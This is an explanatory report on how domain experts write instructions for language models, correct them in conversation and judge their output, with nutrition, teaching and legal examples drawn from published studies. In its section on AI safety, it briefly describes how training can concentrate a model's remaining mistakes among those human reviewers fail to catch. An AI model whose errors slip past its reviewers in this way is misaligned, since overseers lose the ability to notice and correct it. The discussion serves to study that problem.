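# How Domain Experts Instruct and Evaluate Language Models Through Dialogue

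## Background: what experts do when they instruct and judge a language model

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and generates new text a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Domain experts, meaning people with trained, working knowledge of a field such as medicine, law or teaching, now help develop these systems as well as use them. They tell a model what a good answer in their field requires and object when it gets something wrong, and developers pay them to judge its output. Many of them know little about AI. The results depend heavily on whether an expert can explain what a good answer needs and notice when an answer falls short.

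Nutrition is a convenient running example because two studies of dietary chatbots together cover most of what experts do when they instruct and judge a model. The studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the reported error rates are out of date, but the tasks they gave experts are still common.

### The four jobs

Suppose a dietitian wants a chatbot that explains to shoppers whether a packaged food suits their diet. One task is to write its instructions, which form part of the prompt. The prompt is all the text a person gives a model, including background material and examples. Szymanski, Wimer and colleagues (2024) built such an assistant in *Integrating Expertise in LLMs*. Twelve registered dietitians first criticised GPT-4's explanations of five supermarket products. The researchers turned the criticisms into a template of instructions, which six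 of the dietitians then revised in two focus groups. The dietitians replaced percentages of "daily value", which assume a 2,000-calorie diet, with plain amounts marked high or low, and had sugar converted into teaspoons. They also required brand names for any suggested substitute, because GPT-4 had been recommending products that no shop sold, such as an almond-based cottage cheese.

Correcting the model in conversation differs from writing instructions that must anticipate every client, because the expert only has to fix the answer on the screen. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations said a canned soup had "a healthy dose" of potassium. A dietitian advising someone with advanced kidney disease, who may have to limit potassium, would need to object immediately and get a new answer for that client. The focus groups worked in a way that fell between the two. They agreed on what was wrong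 with an answer, then had the researchers change the standing instructions and generate the answer again.

Experts also supply judgements for training. For *Ask the experts* (2024), Balloccu, Reiter and colleagues collected 2,448 descriptions of dietary struggles from online workers and had ChatGPT write 40 supportive replies to each. They divided the resulting 97,920 texts among 13 nutrition experts, who marked each text safe or unsafe. Developers can train another model on labels like these. They can also ask people which of two outputs is better and use the answers to train a reward model, which learns to predict such judgements and then scores the outputs of the model being trained.

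The experts' remaining job is to evaluate finished output. Before any focus group met, each of the twelve dietitians had rated 15 of GPT-4's explanations on a five-point scale. Mean accuracy was 3.77 when the prompt contained only the product's name and size, 4.23 when it included the nutrition label and ingredients, and 4.40 when it also described a client's dietary goals. These scores are decent, but an average can hide errors that a professional would refuse to pass on to a client. In the same sessions, the same dietitians pointed out that some explanations warned people on low-sodium diets against products that met the federal definition of low sodium, and that others presented gluten-free food as healthier for everybody.

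An expert's approval of a text also doesn't show that the text helps anyone. Balloccu and colleagues' experts marked about 85% of the replies safe, but later complained in interviews that many of the safe ones were useless. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a trial that measured effects on users. The researchers started with a rule-based chatbot that commented on people's food diaries, and added a language model to rephrase its messages and another to offer counselling. They found little or no effect on anything they measured.

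In practice, these jobs overlap. In Balloccu and colleagues' project, the safe-or-unsafe labels first guided changes to the prompts, then became part of a published dataset, and finally supported a conclusion about ChatGPT, which the experts unanimously considered unfit for unsupervised use. The jobs are still worth distinguishing, since someone who reliably spots a bad answer may be poor at writing the instruction that would have prevented it.

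### What a correction changes

A model does not retain a conversation from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". To continue a chat, the software resends the earlier messages, both the person's and the model's, along with the new one, and the model generates its reply from all of this text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the text available at one time to a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data. When a conversation exceeds this memory's maximum size, the software may condense or drop the oldest turns, which can remove a correction the person made early on.

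If a dietitian mentions kidney disease in her third message, the model can take it into account in its fourth reply because that message is still in the input. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change, so another dietitian who opens a new chat the next day starts without the correction.

A correction can outlast the conversation in two ways. First, some products save notes and load them into later sessions, so the correction can survive as text for the same user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, lists what enters the input before the user types anything: a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the user never sees, and then a file of notes from previous sessions that includes "mistakes to avoid". Second, if a developer later trains a model on the conversation, the correction may alter the model's behaviour for everyone.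 Whether developers train on conversations depends on the terms of the service. OpenAI, for instance, does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents.

### Three kinds of skill

People usually call in experts for their subject knowledge. When GPT-4 said that a fruit cup had benefits for digestion, this knowledge let the dietitians see that the cup held too little fibre to be worth mentioning. They needed no background in AI to do this, and only two of the twelve had ever used AI in their nutrition work.

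Domain expertise is separate from knowledge of how models behave, such as which requests a model will handle badly and what form of instruction tends to work. In the focus groups, most of this knowledge about models came from the researchers, who had drafted the template and operated the software. They found that a sample sentence with blanks was the best way to get the wording the dietitians wanted. They also tried to get the assistant to identify which products American food-assistance programmes cover, and concluded that the model could not do it correctly.

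In a more recent case, experts struggled because they lacked this knowledge. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks in the summer of 2025 while it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Eighteen teaching experts wrote sample dialogues. In three workshops, two experts at a time also revised the criteria that a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, would apply to the chatbot. Several experts, though they knew teaching thoroughly, lost track of the task and said what they wanted from the chatbot, when the team needed to know whether the criteria would lead the model judge to sensible scores. Unfamiliarity with AI was probably not the only cause, since many had never attended a design workshop, they had 90 minutes, and they could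 not see the scores change as they edited the criteria.

Skill in communication means conveying what one knows to someone who doesn't know it, which includes finding out what that person has misunderstood. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an expert who was right and knew the subject thoroughly but failed to convey it. They arranged informal debates in which two people who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson, with one of the two assigned to lie. The question in one debate was whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson misread the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never cleared up the mistake, which would have been easy to fix. In a later debate, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the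 honest expert. That debate was about a different problem, so the comparison is only anecdotal.

Studies often mix these skills, which makes their results hard to interpret. The dietitians thought the nutrition assistant had improved, but the process combined their knowledge of food with the researchers' knowledge of GPT-4 and a format that let everyone see the effect of each change immediately. The dietitians who approved the final version had also helped write it. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowledge of food.

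### How researchers measure agreement

Much expert work has no answer key. Researchers therefore ask whether independent experts reach the same verdict on the same items, and call the degree of match inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two experts agree, but it flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take two experts who each check the same 100 chatbot answers:

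| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Expert A fails** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, and each passes 80. If each had handed out those 80 passes at random, both would have passed an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have failed it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa subtracts that amount and expresses what is left as a share of the most that was possible:

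κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each expert had passed only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6. The lower figure is fair because, as the table shows, expert B failed only half of the 20 answers that expert A failed.

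When Balloccu and colleagues had experts label an early batch of ChatGPT's dietary suggestions, agreement was 0.2 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.66 by Randolph's. Both measures handle more than two raters and correct for chance agreement, but Fleiss' estimates chance from how often the raters used each label, while Randolph's treats all labels as equally likely. With two labels, a Randolph value of 0.66 corresponds to raw agreement of 83%. The Fleiss value then implies chance agreement of about 79%, which is high because the experts labelled most of the suggestions "safe". Balloccu and colleagues prefer Randolph's figure because their experts did not know in advance how common each label would be. That is defensible, but 0.2 is more informative for anyone who wants to know whether experts single out the same unsafe texts. The experts disagreed partly over what "safe" meant, and argued at length about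 whether it excluded even a remote risk of harm before settling on no realistic risk.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the raters:

ICC = variation between items / total variation

The total variance in ratings includes differences between the answers, differences between strict and lenient raters, and leftover noise. If differences between the answers account for 0.6 of a total variance of 1.0, the ICC is 0.6. Some versions of the ICC exclude a rater's uniform harshness and others count it as disagreement, so two published ICCs are not always comparable. The ICC also falls when the items are of similar quality, even if the raters are no more erratic than before. Neither kappa nor the ICC measures correctness, so two dietitians who learned the same outdated guideline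 can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Why AI safety researchers care

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. Irving and Askell, then working at OpenAI, began from the premise that what people want is too complicated to write down as rules. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which action or answer is better and train a system on the replies. Because people do not answer reliably, alignment depends on how well they answer as well as on the machine learning.

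Irving and Askell list several reasons why the answers go wrong, among them bias, limited time and capacity for thought, and lack of domain knowledge. To illustrate the last, they note that a person may need to know both medicine and law to say whether an injury counts as medical malpractice, and some questions call for more fields than any one person has mastered. Domain knowledge matters even when a question seems to be about values, because "better" usually mixes values with facts. A system trained on such answers may have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". If a lay rater, someone without training in the subject, likes the line about a healthy dose of potassium, the line is treated as good in training.

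Hiring experts probably helps, but Irving and Askell caution that knowing a subject is not the same as judging well. They point to evidence that expertise often fails to carry over between fields, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Skill at weighing arguments might carry over where knowledge does not, a question they leave for experiments to test. They are fairly hopeful about what experiments could achieve, since developers can train judges, drop those who judge badly, and keep AI systems from answering the kinds of questions people cannot assess.

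*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, still draws on their list of questions for a set of open problems about systematic human error in training. Random errors tend to cancel out as more people rate the same output, but an error that most raters share does not, and a model can learn it. The institute also assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters do, which is the situation scalable oversight research tries to address.

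Training may make such errors harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do alignment research, argues that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so training makes those rarer, while the errors they miss remain. An expert who finds fewer and fewer mistakes might then be looking at a better model, or at one whose remaining mistakes the expert can't detect.

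Recognising a mistake is also of little use to an expert who cannot act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat domain experts as one group of possible overseers for AI systems in high-risk settings, where European Union law requires human oversight. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to tell when to intervene and enough control to do so. A dietitian who spots the sodium error in a transcript, but can neither change the instructions nor stop the reply from reaching the client, has the understanding but lacks the control.

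## Putting expert knowledge into written instructions

Written instructions let an expert influence every answer a model gives, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. But they cover only what the expert thought to write down. Experts leave out a great deal because they take some of their knowledge for granted and can't put some of it into words.

### Knowledge that is hard to state

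In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but has not put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. Similarly, an experienced teacher may see at a glance which idea a pupil has misunderstood but struggle to explain how they could tell.

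In the 1970s and 1980s, builders of expert systems had to write down specialists' knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, and a separate program drew conclusions from the rules. The knowledge in MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing infections, came from doctors. Someone had to interview the specialists, write the rules, try them on cases and go back with questions when the results were wrong. This work was slow and often held projects back more than the reasoning software did, and researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

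As a skill becomes automatic with practice, experts stop noticing its steps and skip them when they explain the task to a beginner, a problem known as the expert blind spot. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the analytical and critical decisions it requires. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* similarly reports that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions. It adds that they may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions, so an expert's account can be wrong as well as incomplete. Both articles take these figures from earlier research, possibly the same research, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

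Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering the steps experts leave out, mainly through observation and detailed interviews about what the expert decides at each point. In one assessment of surgical teaching, experts described 22% more steps when prompted this way, though that was probably far from everything they had left out. Asking more than one expert also seems to help. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found seven articles that explained how the researchers had drawn out experts' knowledge, and all seven teams had interviewed several experts and then reconciled their accounts through rounds of review or discussion.

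When an expert system lacked a rule, it often reached no conclusion or an obviously bad one, so its builders knew that something was missing. A language model instead fills gaps in its instructions with something plausible, which often saves the expert work but makes omissions much harder to notice.

### How beginners write prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that talked an amateur cook through a recipe. The researchers had built a tool that let participants rewrite the chatbot's instructions in plain English and test them without programming.

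Participants chatted with the model until something went wrong, changed the instructions to fix it, and moved on. They rarely checked whether the fix worked in other conversations or had broken something else. If a change worked once, they considered the problem solved, and if it failed once, they tended to conclude that the model couldn't do what they wanted.

The people instructing the chatbot based many of their expectations on their experience of instructing other people. They preferred to tell the chatbot what to do and were reluctant to include sample dialogues, although examples often steered GPT-3 more effectively. A human assistant who hears an instruction once will usually apply it to similar situations, but GPT-3 often did not.

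Some of these findings are now out of date because newer models follow plain instructions far better. The participants' testing habits are more likely to persist because they don't depend on the model. The researchers chose participants for their lack of AI expertise, not for their knowledge of cooking, so the study offers little evidence about what a professional chef would have done.

Later work suggests that missing information matters more than clumsy wording. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions. The students struggled to write and edit prompts even when the problems matched their skill level and software told them whether the generated code was correct.

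*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners struggle because they lack technical vocabulary. The study changed the technical terms in students' prompts and traced how students edited prompts that had failed. The information in a prompt predicted success better than its terminology did, and students often got stuck making trivial edits. This is fairly good news for domain experts, who have the information and may lack only the jargon of AI.

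General advice on prompting may not help much by itself. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) had 16 people use two GPT-4 assistants for help with PowerPoint and Excel. One assistant suggested better prompts and drew on the software's documentation. Its answers were more accurate and relevant, but the participants didn't recognise the difference, and many followed incorrect instructions from the assistants exactly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

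### What an incomplete instruction leaves to the model

An underspecified instruction leaves out requirements that its author has in mind, so quite different answers can comply with it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond to such instructions. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement, for example, was that travel advice should mention any visa rules. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and automated graders checked the output against all of them. The graders agreed with a human checker 95.6% of the time.

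On average, models met a requirement about 23 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so writing it down would have added almost nothing. This figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances.

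That is a bad pattern for experts, because much of what they know is conditional. For example, the potassium in a canned soup matters mainly to clients with kidney disease. The scores may also be too high, because graders were told to pass any answer to which a condition didn't apply. If visa rules matter for a fifth of trips, a model that never mentions visas still scores 80%.

People also seem to be poor at guessing which instructions a model needs. Without any instruction, models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing developers' prompts. Leaving such requirements out is still risky, because a model's default behaviour can change with an update. Across updates, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When prompts did not ask for product descriptions that were easy to skim,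 the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

Writing down every requirement can make a model follow each one less reliably. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each appeared alone. When a prompt contained 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements were hard to satisfy together, such as making a code explanation accessible to a near-beginner and describing how the code handles errors. In other cases the model seemed to miss part of a long list. Using an automated search to choose which requirements to include raised Llama's average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Newer models probably handle longer lists better, so the exact figures will be out of date, but there is still reason to focus instructions on what the model would otherwise get wrong.

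Questions from real users show a similar effect. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" A model rewrote each question to state the missing context, and people checked the rewrites. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search but the original vague questions, GPT-5 reached only about 55.6%. Clearer intent explains only part of the gains from rewriting, because some rewrites also supplied facts the asker may not have known how to state, such as the name of a video game.

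How would an expert discover that an instruction is missing something? Usually by reading outputs until one looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many that takes. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices. Each output then has a 10% chance of exposing the problem (0.2 × 0.5 × 1), and the chance that N independent outputs all fail to expose it is 0.9 to the power N. For a 95% chance of discovery, that has to fall to 5%:

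N = log(0.05) / log(0.9) ≈ 28.4

The expert therefore has to read 29 outputs, or 59 if they notice the violation only half the time. Subject knowledge makes violations easier to notice, but it helps little when the condition is rare. If the requirement applies to only 2% of inputs, even a reader who notices every violation has to read 299 outputs, and may have to start again after the next update. Thinking of the rare cases in advance and testing them deliberately usually takes less work.

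### A worked example

Yang and colleagues also tested lesson planning and health advice. Across these two tasks, models met 83.6% of requirements when the prompt included them and 59.5% when it didn't. Their requirements for lesson plans cover the age group, the pupils' prior knowledge and a backup in case the technology fails.

Suppose a fourth-grade teacher in the United States types: "Write a lesson plan on comparing fractions." She knows her class, and the model doesn't.

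| What the teacher has in mind | What she may get if she leaves it out |
|---|---|
| One 60-minute lesson for fourth grade | A plan for older pupils, or for a whole week |
| The class can already find equivalent fractions | A long review of equivalent fractions |
| Several pupils think bigger numbers make a bigger fraction | Practice pairs such as 2/3 and 5/6, for which that mistake gives the right answer |
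| Two pupils are new to English | Tasks that require long written explanations |
| The projector often fails | Activities that need a screen |
| She wants to know who has understood | A closing discussion in which the confident pupils do the talking |

The third row comes closest to tacit knowledge. Pupils who compare only the size of the numbers will correctly say that 5/6 is bigger than 2/3, so their answer won't show the teacher their mistake. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for 3/8 and 1/2. A good teacher may habitually choose pairs that expose the mistake without ever having stated the rule. She might discover the rule only when she sees the model's practice questions and feels that they are no use.

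A fuller instruction could read:

> Write a 60-minute lesson plan on comparing fractions for a fourth-grade class that can already find equivalent fractions. Several pupils think bigger numbers always make a bigger fraction. Choose pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer, such as 3/8 and 1/2. Have pupils draw both fractions using wholes of the same size before the teacher introduces common denominators. Two pupils are new to English, so include sentence starters for their explanations. If an activity needs a screen, include a paper version. End with one question that every pupil answers alone in writing, and suggest what to do the next day if more than a third get it wrong.

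Most of this version consists of facts about these pupils and choices that depend on knowing how children get fractions wrong. It doesn't ask for a well-organised plan or clear headings because a model will probably provide those anyway. If the teacher only wants a plan for tomorrow, she could start with the short version and correct the draft in conversation. For a tool that other teachers will use, she would have to replace the specific details with general rules, such as telling the model to ask about pupils' common mistakes and choose problems that expose them.

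Some preferences are hard to write down at any length. The teacher may want the plan to sound encouraging but not childish, and "a bit less childish" doesn't specify how much less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an interface that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider and "three paragraphs" a counter. Moving a slider changes the probabilities the model uses to pick its next words, and the interface highlights the passages each control affected. Twelve participants came closer to a target style with these controls than with written prompts alone. The controls help users specify the degree of a preference, but someone still has to think of the preference or recognise it when the software suggests it.

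### Training people to write requirements

*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether beginners can learn to write better requirements. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to two 40-minute training sessions. The control group watched a video tutorial on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised describing a Tetris game and an email proofreader, while a tutoring chatbot compared their descriptions with an expert's list of requirements and hinted at what was missing or wrong. Sometimes the software built a faulty game to show what a learner's description had allowed. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" could produce a Tetris game whose pieces moved upwards.

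Before and after training, participants studied examples of a program's behaviour and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Their score was the average of two percentages: the share of requirements they stated correctly and the share of features that worked in the model's output. It rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the group that practised writing requirements, while the control group gained 0.7 points. After seeing the output of their final prompt, eight of the 15 people trained in requirements meaningfully changed their requirements. Two of the 15 in the control group changed a requirement at all, and most of the rest changed only the wording or nothing.

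The improvement came from fewer omissions, which fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while inaccurate or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. People who omitted more got worse output (a correlation of −0.49), whereas the number of inaccurate requirements had almost no relation to output quality (0.05), perhaps because there were so few of them.

Better requirements correlated with better output, at 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for the newer o3-mini. The correlation rose on only two of the four test tasks, most sharply on the game Connect4, so the increase is weak evidence that requirements matter more as models improve.

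This is encouraging evidence for a short course, but the successful group had practised almost exactly what the test measured and still scored only about 41% afterwards. Ma and colleagues also avoided tasks that needed specialist knowledge, and the examples showed everything participants had to describe. The trial shows that people can learn to turn what they see into requirements, but it did not test whether they can work out what they know and have never said.

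### Experts writing prompts together

PromptHive is a tool that helps subject experts write prompts and learn from one another's attempts. Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues evaluated it in *PromptHive* (2024) with ten people aged 18 to 24 who had written mathematics problems and hints by hand for OATutor, an online tutoring system. They were students or recent graduates, so their expertise was fairly modest, but they knew this job well.

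The tool loads existing problems from a spreadsheet and can pick some at random, which makes it harder to judge a prompt by one convenient case. Users can compare the outputs of different prompt versions, and copy and adapt each other's prompts from a shared library. In 90-minute sessions, each tutor first wrote a prompt for generating hints across a whole college algebra textbook. The group then divided up the book's 59 lessons and chose or adapted a prompt for each. They tailored prompts for 51 lessons and used textbook-wide prompts unchanged for the other eight.

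One participant, a seventh-grade mathematics teacher, first asked GPT-4o for hints suited to pupils with severe learning disabilities, although the textbook was for college students. GPT-4o wrote the hints anyway, and the teacher's final textbook-wide prompt still described special education students. In an interview, the teacher said that a colleague's prompt, which mentioned a college tutor, had made them think about who the hints were for. Another expert's prompt can expose an assumption that a prompt writer would never have thought to question, which is probably the best argument for writing prompts in groups.

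Tutors ran their prompts about 30 times each on average. If each run covered one problem, that would be just enough to catch a fault that appears in one hint out of ten, provided the tutor always noticed it. Tutors could easily miss rarer faults.

The tutors rated the tool 89 out of 100 for usability. On a standard questionnaire, they rated their workload at 26.73 out of 100 with PromptHive and 55.17 by hand, though they rated the manual work from memory. Reza and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the time needed to write the hints by a factor of 30.

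They then tested the hints on learners. They recruited 358 college students online and analysed the 225 who completed at least one lesson. In each lesson, students answered three test questions, worked through five problems with hints, and took the same test again. Scores rose by 8.13 points with PromptHive's hints and 7.47 with the older handwritten ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.688), but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the hints were equally good. Results varied widely between lessons, with PromptHive's hints about 11 points ahead in one and 11 behind in another. No group received hints from a generic prompt, so we also can't tell from this trial how much the tutors' knowledge contributed.

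The hints that students saw also took more than prompting to produce. The researchers generated 30 versions of the hints for each question and selected the most typical one. Two researchers then spent more than nine and a half hours in total correcting the selected hints so that OATutor would display them properly and accept the right answers, even though the prompt had included the system's detailed formatting rules.

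## Reaching a shared understanding over several turns

For a single task, an expert can start with a short request and correct the draft in conversation. However, language models have often done worse when they receive information piece by piece than when they receive it all in one message. Newer models show less of this weakness on some tasks but still have it.

### How two parties come to understand each other

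Suppose a lawyer uploads the lease of a café and types, "Explain the break clause for my client." A break clause lets one side end a lease early. The request doesn't mention whether the client is the landlord or the tenant, and the model's reply explains how the landlord can get the café out. The lawyer corrects it by writing, "My client is the tenant." Linguists call this kind of correction a repair. The lawyer then has to check the model's new answer too.

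Someone has to notice a misunderstanding before it can be corrected. The lawyer was likely to notice advice written for the wrong side. If the model had instead assumed that the tenant was up to date with her rent, the lawyer might not have noticed, because the reply could still have made sense.

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call the work of checking that a partner has understood "grounding". In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. The speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "I see" or a reply that makes sense as the next step. Speaker and listener continue until they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, so people check a phone number more carefully than a joke. They also try to keep their combined effort low,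 so an unsure listener will often ask a short question to avoid a long misunderstanding.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people manage to leave so much unsaid. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and he set out four maxims that cooperative speakers generally follow:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
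- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

A lawyer talking to a colleague who knows the case follows the maxim of quantity by not mentioning whom she represents. If she omits this when talking to a model that has only the lease, the model lacks essential information. Judging what to leave out takes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent knows, believes and intends.

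A model's replies can also make it seem to have understood when it hasn't. When a person gives a fluent, relevant answer, they have usually understood, but a model can produce one from a wrong guess. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people using chatbots with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users repaired misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with a chatbot and 3% with a person. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The chatbots also acknowledged requests very often, which can make a user think the chatbot has understood.

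The same study is often cited for the claim that people clarify three times as often as models. That claim compares users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, with chatbots, which clarified in 2%. The human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the figures don't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have clarified more. The tasks also differed, which makes any direct comparison unreliable.

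Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In one set of logs, 12% of first turns showed signs of trouble, compared with 30% of turns right after a troubled one. Early confusion may cause later confusion, though a difficult request could also cause both.

### The same task, one piece at a time

To measure how much gradual disclosure hurts performance, researchers need to hold the task constant. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this by cutting complete instructions into pieces. One arithmetic problem is to work out how much profit Josh made by renovating and selling a house. In the divided version, the user first asks about the profit, then mentions the purchase price, then the repair costs, and so on. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation.

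They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models from 2025 and earlier, on six kinds of task including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell 39% on average when the information arrived gradually. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could answer several times and got credit for its best attempt.

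Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts by running each task ten times with each model:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model scores 90 in its good runs and 80 in its bad ones when it receives all the information at once. Its aptitude is 90, and its unreliability, the gap between the two scores, is 10. If giving it the information gradually lowers the good runs to 85 and the bad ones to 30, aptitude falls by only 5 points, but unreliability rises to 55. The real results followed this pattern, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average, so an expert who has one successful conversation can't conclude much about the next.

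Part of the problem was that models answered too early. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it made its first attempt in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to invent missing details, which then stay in the text it uses to generate later replies. Models' answers also grew longer with each attempt, which suggests that they were adding to old solutions when they should have discarded parts of them. The timing comparison is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

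*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation. It argues that general-purpose models learn to serve an average user and therefore misread how a particular person expresses a need. When the user's input was rewritten before the model answered, much of the lost performance returned. This explanation attributes less of the problem to unreliable models, but it still supports much the same advice about stating the whole request explicitly.

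The loss doesn't occur on every task. GPT-4o and its smaller version translated a document about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given the whole document. New sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new fact about a client can change an entire legal analysis. Much expert work is probably more like the legal analysis. But the experiments used simulated users and tasks with checkable answers, so they don't measure how large the loss is for real professionals.

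### Newer models

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their simulated users added details, changed details they had already given, and switched from one task to a related one. Every conversation ended with the same request as the original task, so the researchers could grade the last answer in the usual way. GPT 5.5 got these percentages right:

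| | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details added later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details changed | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT 5.5's arithmetic score fell only three points when details were added gradually. On problems from the same collection, GPT-4o's score had fallen from 93.8 to 67.9 in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Tack and colleagues' conversations were shorter, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests progress. Search scores still fell sharply when details were added gradually. The software test had only 50 tasks, so the apparent improvement from 86 to 90 is a difference of two tasks.

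Switching tasks hurt performance most in arithmetic and database work. After two switches in arithmetic, GPT 5.1 could correctly state what the user currently wanted 82% of the time, compared with 96% after two changed details. Losing track of the request was only part of the problem. When the researchers restated the exact current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's database score after switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. Material left over from earlier turns seems to interfere even when the model is given the correct request.

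The database tasks come with optional hints that supply specialist background. Withholding the hints reduced GPT 5.5's score by 3.6% when it received the request all at once and by 9.0% when the request evolved. An expert who plans to work through a problem in conversation therefore has more reason to state background she would normally take for granted.

### Whether models ask when they should

A model could avoid many wrong guesses by asking a question first. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. An example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often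 did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions were even rarer when the models were given relevant documents.

The gap is striking, but there are two reasons to think it is exaggerated. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their successes came from a general tendency to apply that label. The second test called for an answer, which may have made the models less likely to ask questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training is partly responsible for the gap, because human raters tend to reward direct answers.

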